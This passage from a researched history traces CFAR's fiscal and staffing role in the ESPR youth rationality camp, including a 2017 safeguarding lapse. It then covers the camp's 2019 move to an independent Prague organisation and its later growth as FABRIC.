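From 2017, CFAR described a smaller role for itself. The February call named CFAR as the sponsor. CFAR later called the London camp "a program we helped run", and in spring 2018 it wrote that it would "once again be contributing staff". This suggests that the camp had its own team and some outside help, which fits CFAR's explanation that the camp changed its name because most of its staff were not from SPARC.

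### Money, staff and classes

CFAR's best-documented contribution was handling the money. It legally received the grants for all three camps. In a December 2019 financial overview, CFAR (2019) described ESPR as "legally housed within CFAR" but independently funded and managed. SPARC had the same arrangement. CFAR left both camps out of its published figures, so its reported 2018 spending of about $2.6 million can't be used to estimate what ESPR cost. Fiscal sponsors often keep a small share of a grant to cover their work, but there is no public record of whether CFAR did.

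CFAR did not publish a staff list for any of the three camps, but at least one of its employees was at each. SPARC said the employee it was to share with CFAR from 2016 would spend half their time on CFAR's other programs, especially those for gifted young people. Those programs would naturally have included EuroSPARC, but it is unclear whether the employee ever worked on it.

Less is known about CFAR's contribution to the teaching material than about its other contributions. The 2018 classes included CFAR's Murphyjitsu, but CFAR did not claim to have written the curriculum. The 2017 classes covered a broad range of subjects, and the staff resisted making the camp simply CFAR for teenagers, which suggests that CFAR supplied some of the classes but not the whole program.

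CFAR also gained a staff member, Luke Raskopf, who came to it through teaching at ESPR. Raskopf first taught at one of CFAR's main workshops in April 2018, and also took charge of its external communications and helped renovate its new permanent venue in Bodega Bay, California.

### The 2017 grant

A single Open Philanthropy grant to CFAR funded the second and third camps. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants, dates the grant to May 2017 in *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017). The grant was $340,000 over two years, for a two-week camp of about 40 students.

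If CFAR split the money evenly between the 2017 and 2018 camps and spent all of it on them, each camp had $170,000. That is $4,250 for each of 40 students, or about $300 per student per day. The 2016 plan had allowed about $6,000 per student, or $750 per day, so the longer camp was meant to cost almost 30 percent less per student and about 60 percent less per student per day.

The saving per student was probably smaller, because fewer than 40 students seem to have come. With 30 to 35 students in London, the average would be roughly $4,900 to $5,700. If St Andrews had only 20 students, the lowest estimate for that year, the average would rise to $8,500, or about $610 a day, which is still below the daily figure planned for 2016.

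The reserve included in the 2016 figure may explain part of the difference. Some costs, such as a student's return flight, are also the same whether a camp lasts eight days or fourteen. Using volunteers would have lowered the cost further.

### A staffing mistake in 2017

In March 2019 CFAR published an account of its dealings with a man in its community whom others had publicly accused of abuse in September 2018. CFAR considered the allegations credible. The man had worked at the 2017 camp as a volunteer or contractor.

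CFAR wrote that it had not known of any abuse allegations when it let him help. But many of its staff already thought he was sometimes manipulative and often dismissive of ordinary ethical norms, and CFAR called it an "obvious error" to have ignored this when choosing staff for a youth program.

During the camp he invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. Several other staff members stepped in to prevent it, and by then the student had already decided not to go. CFAR believed that no student was harmed, and the invited student agreed that they had not been.

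CFAR did not invite the man to any more youth programs, but later thought it should have banned him from all its events. Once the allegations were public, it told the ESPR students and their parents. The employee left CFAR in November 2018, partly because of the incident and partly because the two sides felt they were heading in different directions.

This episode shows that CFAR's role in the 2017 camp went beyond holding the money. CFAR accepted responsibility for a decision about who could work there and contacted the families afterwards. CFAR's account also confirms that the camp had a director that year but does not name them.

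### The move to Prague

CFAR announced the separation in its newsletter of 30 May 2019. According to Timelines Wiki's summary, ESPR would become a separate organisation under Jan Kulveit and would run that summer's camp from 13 to 23 August.

Kulveit was a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, an alumnus of CFAR's programs, and one of the first organisers of the Czech rationality and effective altruism community. There is no public evidence that Kulveit had worked at the earlier ESPR camps, but the connection to CFAR went back at least to October 2017, when Kulveit was one of eight local effective altruists who helped organise two CFAR workshops in Prague (CFAR, 2017).

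The Prague group had found the venue and handled logistics and operations. CFAR normally found distant workshops a challenge but described working with this group as "incredibly smooth". CFAR returned in 2018 for another workshop, and the Czech Association for Effective Altruism again provided local support. The association also hosted a European reunion that year for 83 CFAR alumni.

By 2019 much of CFAR's European work depended on the Prague organisers. In a progress report that December, CFAR (2019) calculated that 23 percent of the workshop days it had run or co-run in 2018 and 2019 were in Europe. All the European programs were in the Czech Republic except the 2018 ESPR camp and a workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute. The Prague organisers therefore had experience of the kind of work that had overloaded the staff in London, but it is unclear how many of them joined Kulveit's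 new team.

The August camp was the first under the new arrangement. It lasted ten days, which was shorter than the previous two camps and is still ESPR's length today. At the end of the month, CFAR (2019) reported in its newsletter that the camp had just finished and that early reports suggested it was a success. Elizabeth Garrett, a CFAR employee, had helped on site. CFAR explained in its December report that it had sent her to help with the transition, but that Kulveit had organised and run the program independently. CFAR added that "from what we can tell" it had gone "splendidly".

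CFAR praised a camp it no longer ran and gave no attendance or survey figures as evidence. It also did not say where the camp took place.

The legal side of the move is less clear than the change of management. In August CFAR wrote that ESPR had become its own nonprofit, and in the December progress report it called ESPR a new independent organisation. Yet the financial overview, published on 18 December, still described ESPR as legally part of CFAR. That statement may have described 2018, which the overview also covered, and never been updated. Or Kulveit's team may have run the summer camp before the legal transfer was complete. ESPR says only that operations moved to a new European entity in Czechia in 2019. The *FAQs* of PAIR, a sister camp on AI and reasoning, place that entity in Prague.

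### Money for the independent camp

Open Philanthropy continued to fund the camp after the separation. It gave ESPR $510,000 over two years for general support, and wrote on its grant page that the camp "recently became institutionally independent" from CFAR. The page has no date, but Open Philanthropy (2019) included the grant in a 10 October update covering announcements from July, August and September. The decision may have come before the announcement, so the grant could have paid for the August camp or arrived after it.

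The new grant averaged $255,000 a year, 50% more than the previous grant's $170,000. It was also for general support, which can pay for whatever an organisation needs, whereas the 2017 grant was for a particular summer program. Part of the increase may have been for bookkeeping and administration, which a new nonprofit would have had to arrange for itself, but Open Philanthropy did not publish a budget. ESPR's staff reviewed the grant page before publication, as CFAR's had in 2017.

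### Why did the camp leave?

Neither CFAR nor ESPR has publicly explained why the camp left CFAR. CFAR's accounts from August and December 2019 describe who took over and how the first camp went.

CFAR was going through a difficult period. Timothy Telleen-Lawton had replaced Pete Michaud as executive director in early 2018. According to Timelines Wiki, CFAR held no fundraiser in 2018 after the abuse allegations became public, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a fund for reducing catastrophic risks, gave CFAR $150,000 in April 2019 because of the resulting shortfall. The announcement about ESPR came the next month.

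Lack of money is a weak explanation, however. ESPR had its own funding, so giving it up would have saved CFAR little money. Giving it up could have saved staff time, which was also scarce. CFAR reported that its staff was considerably smaller in 2019 than in the previous two years, and that about a third of staff time since 2018 had gone to workshops that recruited and trained programmers for AI safety research. Five of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR by then gave burnout as a substantial reason.

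But SPARC faced the same pressures, and CFAR continued to house and support it in 2019. Unlike SPARC, ESPR was an ocean away from CFAR's office and had an experienced group in Prague that could take it over. These differences may help explain the move, but they do not show who proposed it, or whether CFAR wanted to give up ESPR or the European organisers wanted to leave.

The separation came shortly before CFAR lost its regular support from Open Philanthropy. In December 2019 CFAR disclosed that Open Philanthropy, which had given it about $500,000 a year since 2016, would not continue general support for the time being and was recommending a final grant of $375,000. Open Philanthropy was reducing its support for CFAR just as it increased its support for ESPR, though CFAR did not connect the two decisions.

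### The camp in 2026

The organisation that Kulveit took over has since grown. Open Philanthropy later gave it $4,715,000 for its summer programs and a residency for alumni in London. The organisation began running several camps a year in 2022 and adopted the name FABRIC in 2023. It is still based in Prague and is now funded by Carina Initiatives. It scheduled the 2026 camp in Somerset for 26 July to 5 August. Kulveit is executive director, and Gavin Leech, who runs a research consultancy, leads the camp. Garrett, who has left CFAR, is one of ESPR's instructors.
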